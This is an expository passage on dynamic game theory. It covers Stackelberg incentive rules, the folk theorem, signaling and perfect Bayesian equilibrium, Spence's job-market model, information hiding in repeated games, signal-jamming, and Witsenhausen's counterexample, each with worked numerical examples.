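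Many researchers avoid the problem by restricting the strategies in advance. In *Detectability, Riccati Equations, and the Game-Based Control of Discrete-Time MJLSs* (2025), which concerns linear systems that switch at random between modes, both players must use strategies that are linear in the current state, partly to avoid non-uniqueness and partly to make the equations easier to solve. This gives no reason why a player who remembers the past would ignore it. *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero-Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* instead studies the whole set of equilibrium values. Working backwards from date to date with this set requires allowing strategies that depend on the past, even if costs and dynamics depend only on the current state.

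### A leader who announces a rule

Having many equilibria is useful to a player who can announce and commit to a rule before the others choose. In this setup, called a Stackelberg game, that player is the leader and the others are followers. Suppose U is the leader and wants to minimise the two players' total cost. That total is lowest, at 224, when every effort is 8 and x2 is 4. V still cares only about its own cost, x2² + v0².

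U can announce that it will play −8 at the first date and x1 − 20 at the second. If V plays −8, x1 is 12, U's second move is −8 and x2 is 4, so V's cost is 80. If V plays −7, U's second move is −7, x2 rises to 6 and V's cost is 85. If V plays −9, its cost is also 85. V therefore plays −8 to minimize its own cost, and U gets the best total that any pair of plans could achieve. V's cost is no higher than in the feedback equilibrium.

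If U instead minimised its original cost, which leaves out V's effort, it could push V much further and bring its own cost as close to zero as it liked.

Başar used this in the late 1970s, when nobody knew how to compute a leader's best closed-loop strategy directly. His method first finds the outcome the leader would choose if it controlled every player, then looks for a rule that makes the follower want to play its part in that outcome. In linear-quadratic games, under certain conditions on the costs and dynamics, the leader needs to remember only the current state and the previous one. The method extends to several followers. The leader must be able to commit to the announced rule, since it may be tempted to abandon the rule if a follower deviates.

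*Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) connected these results to incentive and pricing problems in economics. For example, an employer who announces a bonus scheme is also choosing how to respond to actions that others have not yet taken. *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (2024) cites work by Li, Xu and Zhang in which adding one step of memory, so that a strategy could depend on the previous state as well as the current one, changed the equilibrium of simple games.

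### Repeated games and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, threats can be credible. Take the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose they play it forever, and a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1.

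If the players commit to fixed plans, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Whatever the other player plans for a given round, defecting earns more in that round and changes nothing later. Feedback rules don't support cooperation either. Past choices don't affect current payoffs, so the date is the only state to respond to.

If players remember past rounds, each can cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is ½ or more. The threat is credible because once both players expect defection forever, neither gains by cooperating alone. The pair of strategies is therefore subgame perfect, unlike U's threat in the three-move game.

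If the sticky-price firms are patient enough, they can likewise each keep making 2.4 units by threatening to return to the feedback equilibrium after any deviation. This threat is credible, unlike the earlier one to make 12 units for ever, because neither firm would gain by abandoning the punishment on its own.

The general result is the folk theorem. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria. If the players are sufficiently patient, such an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can produce any payoffs that are possible in the one-shot game and that give each player more than the others could hold them down to. In the example, each player must get more than 1, so the players could also take turns cooperating while the other defects, for an average of about 2.5 each.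 With more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin also assume that the possible payoffs satisfy a "full dimensionality" condition, which lets the group reward or punish one player without treating all the others the same way.

Subgame perfection therefore narrows the outcomes much less here than in the three-move game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, recall that the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs become the same as δ approaches 1, and give conditions under which they are already the same at some δ below 1.

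These threats work only if a deviation changes what another player sees. In Dubey and Kaneko's example, 500 players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and those who move next see only which band of width ten the sum falls in. If the sum is 145, no single player can move it out of the band from 140 to 150, so nobody can provoke a response by deviating. Dubey and Kaneko prove that an equilibrium outcome that no single player can visibly change is also an equilibrium of the game with less information. With a continuum of players, each too small to affect what the others observe, this gives an "anti-folk theorem", which says that the equilibria of the repeated game are just those that are equilibria in every round.

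A known last round also undoes cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. Both players defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. But the 1986 paper also shows that a little doubt about the other players' payoffs can restore the outcomes this reasoning rules out. If a game is long but finite and its payoffs are almost certainly the same as in the one-shot game, equilibrium play can come close to any payoffs the folk theorem allows.

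## What is signaling, and how does it tie beliefs to strategies?

Signaling is an action's effect on what other players infer about the actor's private information. In the games so far, no player had private information, so a player could influence a rival only by changing the state or triggering a threat. When players know different things, an action also gives rivals evidence of what the actor knows.

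### What an action reveals

Suppose firm 2 does not know whether firm 1 has low or high production costs and thinks the two are equally likely. A low-cost firm 1 always makes a large output, and a high-cost one does so a quarter of the time. Firm 2 can update its belief with Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of seeing a large output from a low-cost firm by the probability of seeing one at all:

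P(low cost, given a large output) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) = 0.8

If a high-cost firm 1 also produces the large output every time, the same observation leaves the probability at ½. Firm 2 sees the same output in both cases, and its beliefs differ only because it expects a different strategy from firm 1.

What an action reveals depends on the strategy behind it, and the best strategy depends on what others will infer from the action. If firm 2 cuts back more after seeing firm 1 produce a large output, a high-cost firm 1 gains more from imitating a low-cost one. But the more it imitates, the less firm 2 should infer from a large output. Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, say this "circular argument" makes equilibria hard to find in such games. Members of a team can agree beforehand on what their actions will signal.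 Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, point out that players in a game choose their strategies privately, so the others need beliefs about those strategies as well as about the hidden facts.

Private information does not always lead to signaling. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) consider who the information will matter to later. Firm 1's costs don't enter firm 2's profit, but they help firm 2 predict firm 1's future output, so firm 2 will try to infer them. A stock adviser's knowledge may matter only to the client, in which case the adviser signals only if doing so benefits the adviser. If firm 1 has a breakdown that lasts one day, its output may reveal the breakdown, but no one will use that information because it won't matter by the next date.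 Ouyang and colleagues also don't count the punishments of repeated games as signaling, because a player who defects in answer to a defection is reacting to an action that carried no private information.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Subgame perfection requires best replies after every history, but a player who cannot tell which of several histories has happened has no best reply until they assign probabilities to them. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore consists of both strategies and beliefs. Sequential rationality requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every date onwards, whatever that player has observed, given their beliefs and the other players' strategies. Consistency requires the beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

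Bayes' rule is undefined after an action that has probability zero under the strategies, because it would require dividing by zero. The usual definition of equilibrium for simple signaling games allows any belief after such an action, and *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) uses this definition too. For games whose state changes over time, Ouyang and colleagues add the requirement that beliefs give zero probability to any course of events that could not have happened under any strategies.

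Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named perfect Bayesian equilibrium, according to *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026). They developed it for games in which players see each other's actions and hold independent private information. Researchers still have to adapt the definition to new kinds of game. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) does so for a game in which players choose when to stop. The state of that game has to include the less informed player's belief, so a feedback rule responds to beliefs as well as to physical quantities like a price.

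In the simplest signaling game, a sender with a private type, such as "low cost", makes one move, and a receiver sees it and responds. The equilibrium is separating if each type makes a different move, so the move reveals the type. It is pooling if every type makes the same move, and semi-separating if it falls between the two, as when a high-cost firm imitates a low-cost one only some of the time.

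### A game with a hidden number

Player 1 knows a number θ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and picks an action a. Player 2 sees only y, the sum of a and Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s, and then picks b. Player 1 minimises (a − θ)² + 2kθb, where k is a positive constant, and player 2 minimises (b − θ)².

Player 2 wants to guess θ. Player 1 wants a to be close to θ but does worse when player 2 guesses well, somewhat like a trader who wants to buy more of a share when it is worth more but pays a higher price once the market infers its value. If player 2 could not react to y, player 1 would play a = θ.

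Now let player 2 react with the rule b = λy. The noise averages out, so player 1 expects b to be λa and minimises (a − θ)² + 2kλθa. The best action is a = αθ, with

α = 1 − kλ

Player 2 in turn expects a = αθ, and its best guess is the average value of θ given y. For Gaussian variables this is b = λy, with

λ = α / (α² + s)

An equilibrium needs an α and a λ that satisfy both equations. The best reply to a linear rule in this game is also linear, so at a solution neither player can gain by switching to any other rule, linear or not. The game may also have nonlinear equilibria. The noise makes every y possible, so Bayes' rule always applies and each solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

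When k = 1 and s = 1, player 2 uses λ = ½ if it expects a = θ, and player 1's best response is then α = ½. But if player 2 expects α = ½, it lowers λ to 0.4, and player 1 raises α to 0.6. If the players keep adjusting in this way, α settles at about 0.57 and λ at about 0.43. Player 1 chooses an action closer to zero than it would otherwise like, in order to hide θ.

In any linear equilibrium, player 1's average cost is (1 − α)² + 2kλα. Since kλ = 1 − α, this simplifies to 1 − α², or about 0.675 here. Player 2's cost is the variance remaining in its belief, s/(α² + s), or about 0.755. That cost would be 1 if player 2 observed nothing and 0.5 if player 1 played a = θ.

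That variance depends on α, which is part of player 1's strategy. In an ordinary LQG control problem, the accuracy of the Kalman filter depends only on the system and the gauges, so an engineer can calculate it before choosing a control rule. Vasal and Anastasopoulos show that this no longer holds when players with private information use linear strategies. The gauge is now the rival's action, and the rival chooses how strongly that action depends on the hidden number.

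Player 1 would like to hide even more. If it could publicly commit to α = 0.4, player 2 would lower λ to about 0.345, and player 1's cost would fall from 0.675 to about 0.636. But this commitment is not credible, because player 2 sees only y and not the rule that produced it. If player 2 expected α = 0.4 and used λ = 0.345, player 1 would be better off switching to α = 0.655.

### Where three equilibria come from

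With k = 0.2 and s = 0.01, player 1 cares less about player 2's guess and the noise is much smaller. Combining the two equations gives

α³ − α² + (k + s)α − s = 0

which for these numbers is (α − 0.2)(α² − 0.8α + 0.05) = 0. There are three solutions, and all three are equilibria.

| α | λ | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | 4.66 | 0.995 | 0.682 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
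| 0.732 | 1.34 | 0.465 | 0.018 |

Heavy shading and a strong reaction are best responses to each other. If player 2 multiplies y by 4, player 1 shades a down to a fifth of θ. There is so little noise that player 2 can still read the shaded action, but it has to multiply y by a large number to recover θ, which is why it uses 4. Light shading and a mild reaction are best responses to each other for the same reason.

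Player 2's best λ rises from 0 at α = 0 to a peak of 5 at α = 0.1, then falls because a less shaded action needs less magnifying. This can happen three times because player 1's equation, the straight line λ = 5 × (1 − α), crosses that curve at three points. With more noise, player 2 would react much less to a heavily shaded action. When k + s is at least ⅓, the cubic rises throughout and has only one solution.

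Başar's small shocks would not remove these extra equilibria. In the three-move game, a shock made U's threat reduce U's own payoff, because U sometimes had to carry it out. Here every y occurs with positive probability density, and each player's rule is the only best reply to the other's. The players need to expect the same one of three consistent outcomes, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which.

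Both players prefer the equilibrium at α = 0.732, even though it reveals the most about θ, which player 1 wants to hide. At α = 0.068, player 1 gives up almost all of its preferred action, yet player 2 still removes about a third of its uncertainty. *Quadratic Privacy-Signaling Games and the MMSE Information Bottleneck Problem for Gaussian Sources* (2020) similarly finds that when a sender wants privacy, some linear equilibria are better for both sides than any other equilibrium.

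The 0.732 equilibrium is also the only one that play returns to after a small error. If player 2 expects 0.7, it uses λ = 1.4, player 1 replies with 0.72, and the next round gives about 0.728. If player 2 expects 0.21 near the 0.2 equilibrium, player 1 replies with 0.224, which is further away. Play that starts near 0.068 also moves away from it. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that, in finite signaling games, common learning algorithms converge to a separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it and it is strict, meaning that each player's choice is the only best one. With finitely many actions, a slightly wrong belief leaves the best action in a strict equilibrium unchanged. In the θ game, such a belief always shifts the best action a little, so a unique best reply doesn't guarantee convergence.

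The θ game has no equilibrium in which player 1 reveals nothing. If player 2 ignored y, player 1 would play a = θ, and player 2 would then gain by using y. An uninformative equilibrium does exist when the sender's action is useful only as a message. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) studies a sender who is penalized for transmitting a hidden Gaussian number over a noisy channel. If the receiver ignores the message, the sender has no reason to put anything in it, so an uninformative equilibrium always exists. An informative equilibrium with linear rules exists alongside it only if the penalty is small enough relative to the noise.

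### Paying to reveal

In other games the informed player wants the others to learn what it knows. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Group I workers are worth 1 to an employer and Group II workers are worth 2. A level of education y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, and in this example education does not affect productivity. The employer offers a wage equal to the productivity it expects from someone with that education.

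Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II and anyone else to Group I. Reaching y* then raises a worker's wage from 1 to 2, and workers have no reason to choose any level other than 0 or y*. Group I workers stay at 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. Group II workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, hiring confirms the employer's belief. Spence called such beliefs "self-confirming" and noted that an equilibrium is a fixed point, as it is in the θ game.

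There are infinitely many of these separating equilibria, and those with a higher y* cost Group II more without sorting the workers any better. If the groups are equally large, employers would pay everyone 1.5 without signaling. With y* = 1.5, Group I workers earn 1 and Group II workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after the cost of education, so everyone is worse off with signaling. Group II can gain from signaling when it is a minority. If it makes up a fifth of the workers, the wage without signaling would be 1.2, while separation at y* = 1.2 leaves each Group II worker with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

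The signal works only because it costs the more productive workers less. If it cost both groups the same, any level worth choosing for one would be worth choosing for the other. Spence adds that the available levels must also be closely spaced. If workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the less productive Group I, and three would cost the more productive Group II more than they would gain in wages.

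Pooling equilibria also exist. If the two groups are the same size, nobody gets any education when the employer pays 1.5 to workers without it and 2 only to those with more than one unit. Since no worker gets that much education, the employer never sees evidence against its belief about those who would. Everyone can also end up with the same positive amount, such as 0.4 units, if the employer assumes that anyone with less is in Group I. The requirement then persists even though it gives the employer no information about which group a worker is in.

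Many of Spence's equilibria rest on beliefs about choices that nobody makes. In the θ game, by contrast, Bayes' rule determines every belief, and the multiple equilibria come from the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the "intuitive criterion" to narrow down beliefs like those in Spence's model. Take the equilibrium with y* = 1.5, and suppose an applicant has 1.2 units. A Group I worker could not gain from this even at a wage of 2, since 2 − 1.2 is less than 1, but a Group II worker could. The employer should therefore infer Group II, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument rules out every y* clearly above 1.

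Firms can also give up current profit to signal that their costs are low. In *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017) analysed a market in which each firm knows its own cost but sees only a price affected by random demand shocks. Each firm produces more than would maximise its current profit, because a lower price leads rivals to think its costs are low and cut their output. Low-cost firms expand more because extra output costs them less and they gain more when rivals cut back. The price therefore carries information about costs, and over time firms learn their rivals' average cost, but not which rival has which cost.

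### Ignoring information to hide it

Bonatti and colleagues point out that traders with private information about a share do the opposite and trade less to keep their advantage. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how much an informed player should hold back. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) reviews their theory, including this example.

A fair coin selects state a or state b for the whole game, and only player 1 learns which. In every round, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 2 then pays player 1 according to the table for the true state.

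| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After each round both players see the two choices but not the payment, which would give the state away.

If there is only one round, player 1 should use what it knows and play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Player 2 can only guess, so player 1 gets ½ on average. But if the game is repeated and player 2 knows this strategy, the first move reveals the state. From then on, player 2 plays Right in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 gets 0.

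Player 1 can instead ignore the information and choose Top or Bottom with equal probability. Whichever column player 2 picks, player 1 wins with probability ¼, because the column must fit the state and player 1 must also pick the right row. This reveals nothing, so player 1 can do it in every round. If the number of rounds is known, player 1 does even better by ignoring the information until the last round and using it then.

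| Rounds | Total from using the information at once | Total from ignoring it | Total from using it only in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Revealing a little doesn't help in the long run either. If player 2 assigns probability p to state a and player 1 reveals nothing more, the best average payoff player 1 can secure is p × (1 − p), which is ¼ at p = ½. If player 1 instead plays so that the belief moves to ¾ or ¼ with equal probability, the average payoff from then on is only 3/16.

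In other games some leakage is best. Renault gives one with the following payments to player 1, again with equally likely states.

| | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and pays 0. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 plays Right and pays 0 on average. Player 1 can do better by picking a row once and keeping to it, choosing Top with probability ¾ in state a and ¼ in state b. After seeing Top, player 2 believes the state is a with probability ¾. Player 2 then pays an average of 3 for Left, 1 for Middle and 1 for Right, so player 1 gets at least 1 per round. By symmetry, player 1 also gets at least 1 per round after choosing Bottom.

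Aumann and Maschler proved a general rule behind both examples. Let u(p) be what player 1 can secure per round without revealing anything when the belief is p. In a long game, player 1 gets the highest average of u that it can reach by spreading the belief out around p, called the concavification of u. In the first example the concavification equals u, so player 1 should reveal nothing. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended the rule from long-run averages to other payoffs that don't depend on any finite number of early rounds. Player 1 can still secure the concavified amount, but player 2 may be unable to hold player 1 to it, and then the game has no value.

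Beliefs and strategies depend on each other even in these zero-sum games. Renault notes that player 2 can work out its belief only if it knows player 1's strategy. The same dependence appears in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), where a defender knows which asset is the real one and an attacker watches the defender's moves for clues. The attacker's formula for updating its belief contains the defender's strategy for each asset that could be the real one.

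### Jamming a rival's inference

A player can also distort what others infer without having private information. Suppose nobody knows a worker's talent, including the worker. Talent has mean 0 and variance 1, luck also has variance 1, and this year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Next year's wage will equal the talent employers expect after seeing this output. Employers subtract expected effort from output and attribute half of the remainder to talent, because talent and luck vary equally.

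One more unit of effort therefore raises next year's wage by ½. If effort e costs the worker e²/2, the worker chooses e = ½. Employers know this and subtract ½, so they learn as much about talent as they would if nobody made any effort. The worker still makes the effort because employers would go on subtracting ½ even if effort dropped to zero. The wage would then fall by ¼, while the worker would save only 1/8.

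Bengt Holmström developed this model of career concerns. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in Holmström's 1999 paper and found that its conclusions still hold in substance.

The name "signal-jamming" comes from *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), which applies the idea to an established firm and a new entrant. Everybody knows the established firm's characteristics, but the entrant doesn't know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to judge whether to stay. The established firm competes harder to lower that profit and distort the entrant's inference. In older theories of predation, a firm fights to convince others that it is tough, which is signaling in the usual sense because the firm knows something about itself that others don't.

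A better-informed player may end up jamming as well. In the model of Sarıtaş and colleagues, let the hidden number and the channel noise both have variance 1, and let a message x cost the sender x²/4. A sender who wants an accurate estimate transmits the number itself, and the receiver halves what arrives. Now suppose the sender wants the estimate to be 1 too low. It subtracts 2 from the number, but the receiver expects this and adds the 2 back before halving. The estimate is unchanged, and the sender's average transmission cost rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Including the estimate's error relative to the sender's target, the sender's total cost is 2.75, compared with 2 in the uninformative equilibrium, so it would prefer the receiver to ignore it.

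Both effects occur in the market that Bonatti and colleagues studied. Part of each firm's extra output is the same whatever its cost. Rivals allow for this part, so they learn nothing from it, but no firm can profitably leave it out. The rest depends on the firm's cost and reveals information about it. Together, the two parts push the expected price below what it would be if all costs were public. As the firms learn, each new price changes their beliefs less, so the motive to signal weakens and the expected price rises. The analysis covers only equilibria with linear strategies, and none exists if the motive to signal is too strong.

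## How hard can signaling make a problem?

Signaling can make a problem very hard even when the players want the same thing. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published an LQG problem with two controllers who share one cost. He proved that linear rules are not the best, although most control theorists had expected them to be for an LQG problem. Nobody has yet found the best rules.

### Two controllers, one cost

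A number x0 starts out Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x0 exactly and moves it to x1 = x0 + u1. The second controller sees only y = x1 + w, where w is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and subtracts u2, leaving x2 = x1 − u2. Both controllers want to minimise the average of

k² × u1² + x2²

The first controller observes the state exactly but is penalized for moving it, while the second can move it without penalty but observes it with noise. Researchers usually test their methods at k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so the penalty for a move of u1 is 0.04 × u1² and x0 has a variance of 25.

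If the second controller also knew x0, the first would do nothing, the second would subtract x0, and the cost would be zero. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that the same holds for any number of controllers in a row if only the last state counts. The difficulty comes entirely from the second controller not seeing x0, even though the two can agree on their rules in advance.

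Suppose the first controller uses a linear rule and multiplies x0 by t. Its effort costs 0.04 × 25 × (1 − t)², which is just (1 − t)². The second controller then estimates x1 from y, as in the θ game, and the total cost is

(1 − t)² + 25t² / (25t² + 1)

Leaving x0 alone (t = 1) costs 0.9615, moving it all the way to zero (t = 0) costs 1, and halving it costs 1.11. The minimum is 0.96, at both t = 0.958 and t = 0.042, so the best linear rule improves on doing nothing by less than 0.2%. When t is close to 1, x1 varies so widely that the second controller can filter out almost none of the noise in its reading. Shrinking x1 enough to reduce that error much costs nearly as much as removing x0 altogether.

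### Why steps work better

The first controller can do much better by moving the state to one of a few values. Suppose it moves x0 to 4 if x0 is positive and to −4 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to work out the sign, which it gets wrong only if the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, about 3 times in 100,000. The effort adds 0.363 to the total cost, and the mistakes add 0.002.

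With more levels, the first controller needs less effort, because no starting point is far from a level. Suppose it rounds x0 to the nearest multiple of 7. The distance it moves the state is spread almost evenly between −3.5 and 3.5, so its mean square is 49/12 and the effort costs 0.04 × 49/12 = 0.163. The second controller also rounds y to the nearest multiple of 7. It picks the wrong multiple when the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction, which happens about once in 2,150 cases. Each mistake costs 49, so mistakes add 0.023 to the average cost, for a total of 0.186.

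| First controller's rule | Cost of effort | Cost of remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave x0 alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (t = 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two values, −5 and 5 (Witsenhausen) | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Two values, −4 and 4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Four sloping steps on each side of zero (Kron and colleagues) | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

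The last rule comes from Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. They improved the two controllers' rules in turn, without assuming a shape for either. They started at k = 3, where the first controller does almost nothing, and gradually lowered k to 0.2. Steps appeared once k had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Their steps slope slightly because a small slope reduces effort more than it increases error. In the rounding rule, suppose x1 rises by 0.04 for each unit of x0 within a step. The first controller then moves the state 4% less, which reduces effort by about 0.013. The second controller cannot detect the slope through the noise, which adds about 0.007 to the error. With a few more misreadings included, the total of effort and error falls to about 0.18.

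### Why the best rules are hard to find

The linear rule with t = 0.958 and the second controller's reply, u2 = 0.958 × y, form a Nash equilibrium. Under this reply, the noise adds 0.92 to the cost whatever the first controller does, so the first controller gains nothing by rounding. If the first controller leaves x0 nearly alone, the second controller cannot gain by rounding either. The two controllers can reach a cost of 0.17 only by changing both rules together.

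Averaging two good rules can also produce a bad one. Rounding to multiples of 7 has a cost of 0.186, and so does rounding to the values halfway between them, such as −3.5 and 3.5. The average of these two rules has levels only 3.5 apart, so the second controller often confuses neighbouring levels, and the cost is about 0.7 even with the best possible estimate. In an ordinary LQG control problem, one can write the rules so that the cost of the average of two rules is never higher than the average of their costs. A search that lowers the cost step by step therefore reaches the optimum. In Witsenhausen's problem, it can stop at a poor solution.

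Zhu and Başar found the same trouble with three controllers acting in sequence, even when the first two must use linear rules. Each later controller sees only a noisy reading of the state left by the one before it. With k = 0.2 for both of the first two, σ = 5 and noise of variance 1, they found three local minima. In one, the first controller exerts nearly all the control, and in another, the last controller does. Both have a cost of 0.958. In the third, the first two share the control, and the cost is 0.901. Sharing has the lowest cost only when the variance of x0 is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, the best rules switch abruptly to one of the other two minima.

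This difficulty does not arise in every team. In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved that linear rules are best in an LQG team if every player whose observations depend on another's action also knows what that other player knew. In 1987 Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar showed that linear rules are also best in a family of two-controller problems whose cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains the product u1u2, because x2² is (x0 + u1 − u2)². If the second controller had to estimate x0 instead of x1, the cost would not contain this product and linear rules would be best.

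### Has anyone found the optimum?

By late 2026 researchers knew when linear rules are optimal, but not the lowest possible cost at the benchmark. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves that a linear rule is optimal for every k if σ is at most ½. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ increases. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the benchmark value of k.

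This threshold is well above the value of k at which Kron and colleagues first saw steps. The two results are compatible because the gains from nonlinear rules can be tiny just below the threshold. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 parameter pairs below the boundary and found improvements over the linear rule at only 39. They note that such searches can miss gains that come only from rare, extreme values of x0.

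Lu and Li also proved that under the best rule below the boundary, the ratio x1/x0 never settles to a single value, however far x0 is from zero. The ratio would behave this way if the steps kept getting wider in proportion to their distance from zero. The result rules out any formula made from a finite number of polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms, even one with finitely many separate pieces. It does not rule out simple rules that come very close to the optimum.

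The numerical records suggest that such rules exist. Earlier methods had already reached costs of 0.1673 and 0.1671, and the method by Kron and colleagues lowered the cost only to 0.1669. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports a still lower cost for an algorithm from 2017. But these small improvements do not prove that the optimum is near, because all these searches could be missing a better type of rule.

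A proof needs a lower bound that no pair of rules can beat. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived one in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* and showed that suitable rounding strategies are always within a constant factor of the optimum. In their calculations, that factor was never larger than 8. The constant-factor guarantee is far weaker than the close agreement between the numerical records, but it holds for every k and σ. Linear rules have no such guarantee, since they can be worse than rounding by an arbitrarily large factor.

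### A problem as hard as colouring a map

The problem is also hard computationally. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) studied a version in which the state, the noise and the moves are whole numbers and the probabilities can be anything. They proved that deciding whether any pair of rules keeps the cost below a given limit is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would therefore give fast methods for a large class of other problems, such as finding short routes through many cities, for which none is known.

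A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose x0 is 0 or 40 and the noise is −20 or +20, so a reading of 20 could come from either starting value. If the first controller moves 40 to 41, the readings are −20 or 20 when x0 is 0 and 21 or 61 when x0 is 40, so the second controller can tell them apart. If the noise can confuse any two of three starting values, the first controller needs three different shifts, such as −1, 0 and 1.

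Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, built on this connection with colouring. Each starting value is a point, a line joins any two points that the noise can confuse, and the shifts are the colours. In the problems Olshevsky constructed, errors carry a very large penalty, so the first controller must give joined points different colours while keeping the average squared shift small. Olshevsky proved that even finding a rough approximation to the best solution is hard. With n starting values, no fast method can guarantee a cost within a factor of n^1.9 of the optimum unless every NP-complete problem also has a fast method.

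These theorems rule out a fast general method that would take any two distributions and return the best rules. They do not show that Witsenhausen's original problem is hard to compute, because its distributions are Gaussian and only k and σ vary. Olshevsky says that the hardness results have no implications for the original problem.

### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Witsenhausen's second controller only has to work out what the first one did. When several players act repeatedly and each sees the state through a private noisy channel, each must also estimate what the others believe, what the others think it believes, and so on. Robert Townsend's 1983 article *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* describes this regress among firms whose investment depends on prices that other firms' investment helps to set.

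The Kalman filter normally replaces a player's history of readings with one estimate, but one estimate is no longer enough in the following example. Suppose demand starts out Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then changes by a shock of variance 1 between the first and second dates. At each date, two firms take separate readings of demand, with independent errors of variance 1. Firm 1's readings are r1 and r2.

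First, firm 1 estimates demand. After the first reading, its estimate is r1/2, with variance ½. The shock raises this variance to 3/2, so the filter moves the estimate three-fifths of the way towards the second reading, to 0.2 × r1 + 0.6 × r2.

Second, firm 1 estimates firm 2's estimate. Firm 2 has combined its own readings in the same way, but firm 1 can't see them. Its best guess of each reading is its own best estimate of demand at that date. For the first date this is 0.4 × r1 + 0.2 × r2, because the later reading also says something about earlier demand. Its guess of firm 2's estimate is therefore

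0.2 × (0.4 × r1 + 0.2 × r2) + 0.6 × (0.2 × r1 + 0.6 × r2) = 0.2 × r1 + 0.4 × r2

Third, firm 1 estimates what firm 2 thinks firm 1's estimate is. The same calculation gives 0.16 × r1 + 0.28 × r2.

The ratio of the weights on the two readings is different for each answer, so firm 1 cannot work out the second and third answers from the first. If it reads 3 and then 0, it estimates demand at 0.6 and expects firm 2's estimate to be 0.6 as well. If it reads 0 and then 1, it again estimates demand at 0.6 but expects firm 2's estimate to be 0.4. Two numbers are enough after two dates because there are only two readings, but each further date adds another reading that firm 1 may need to remember.

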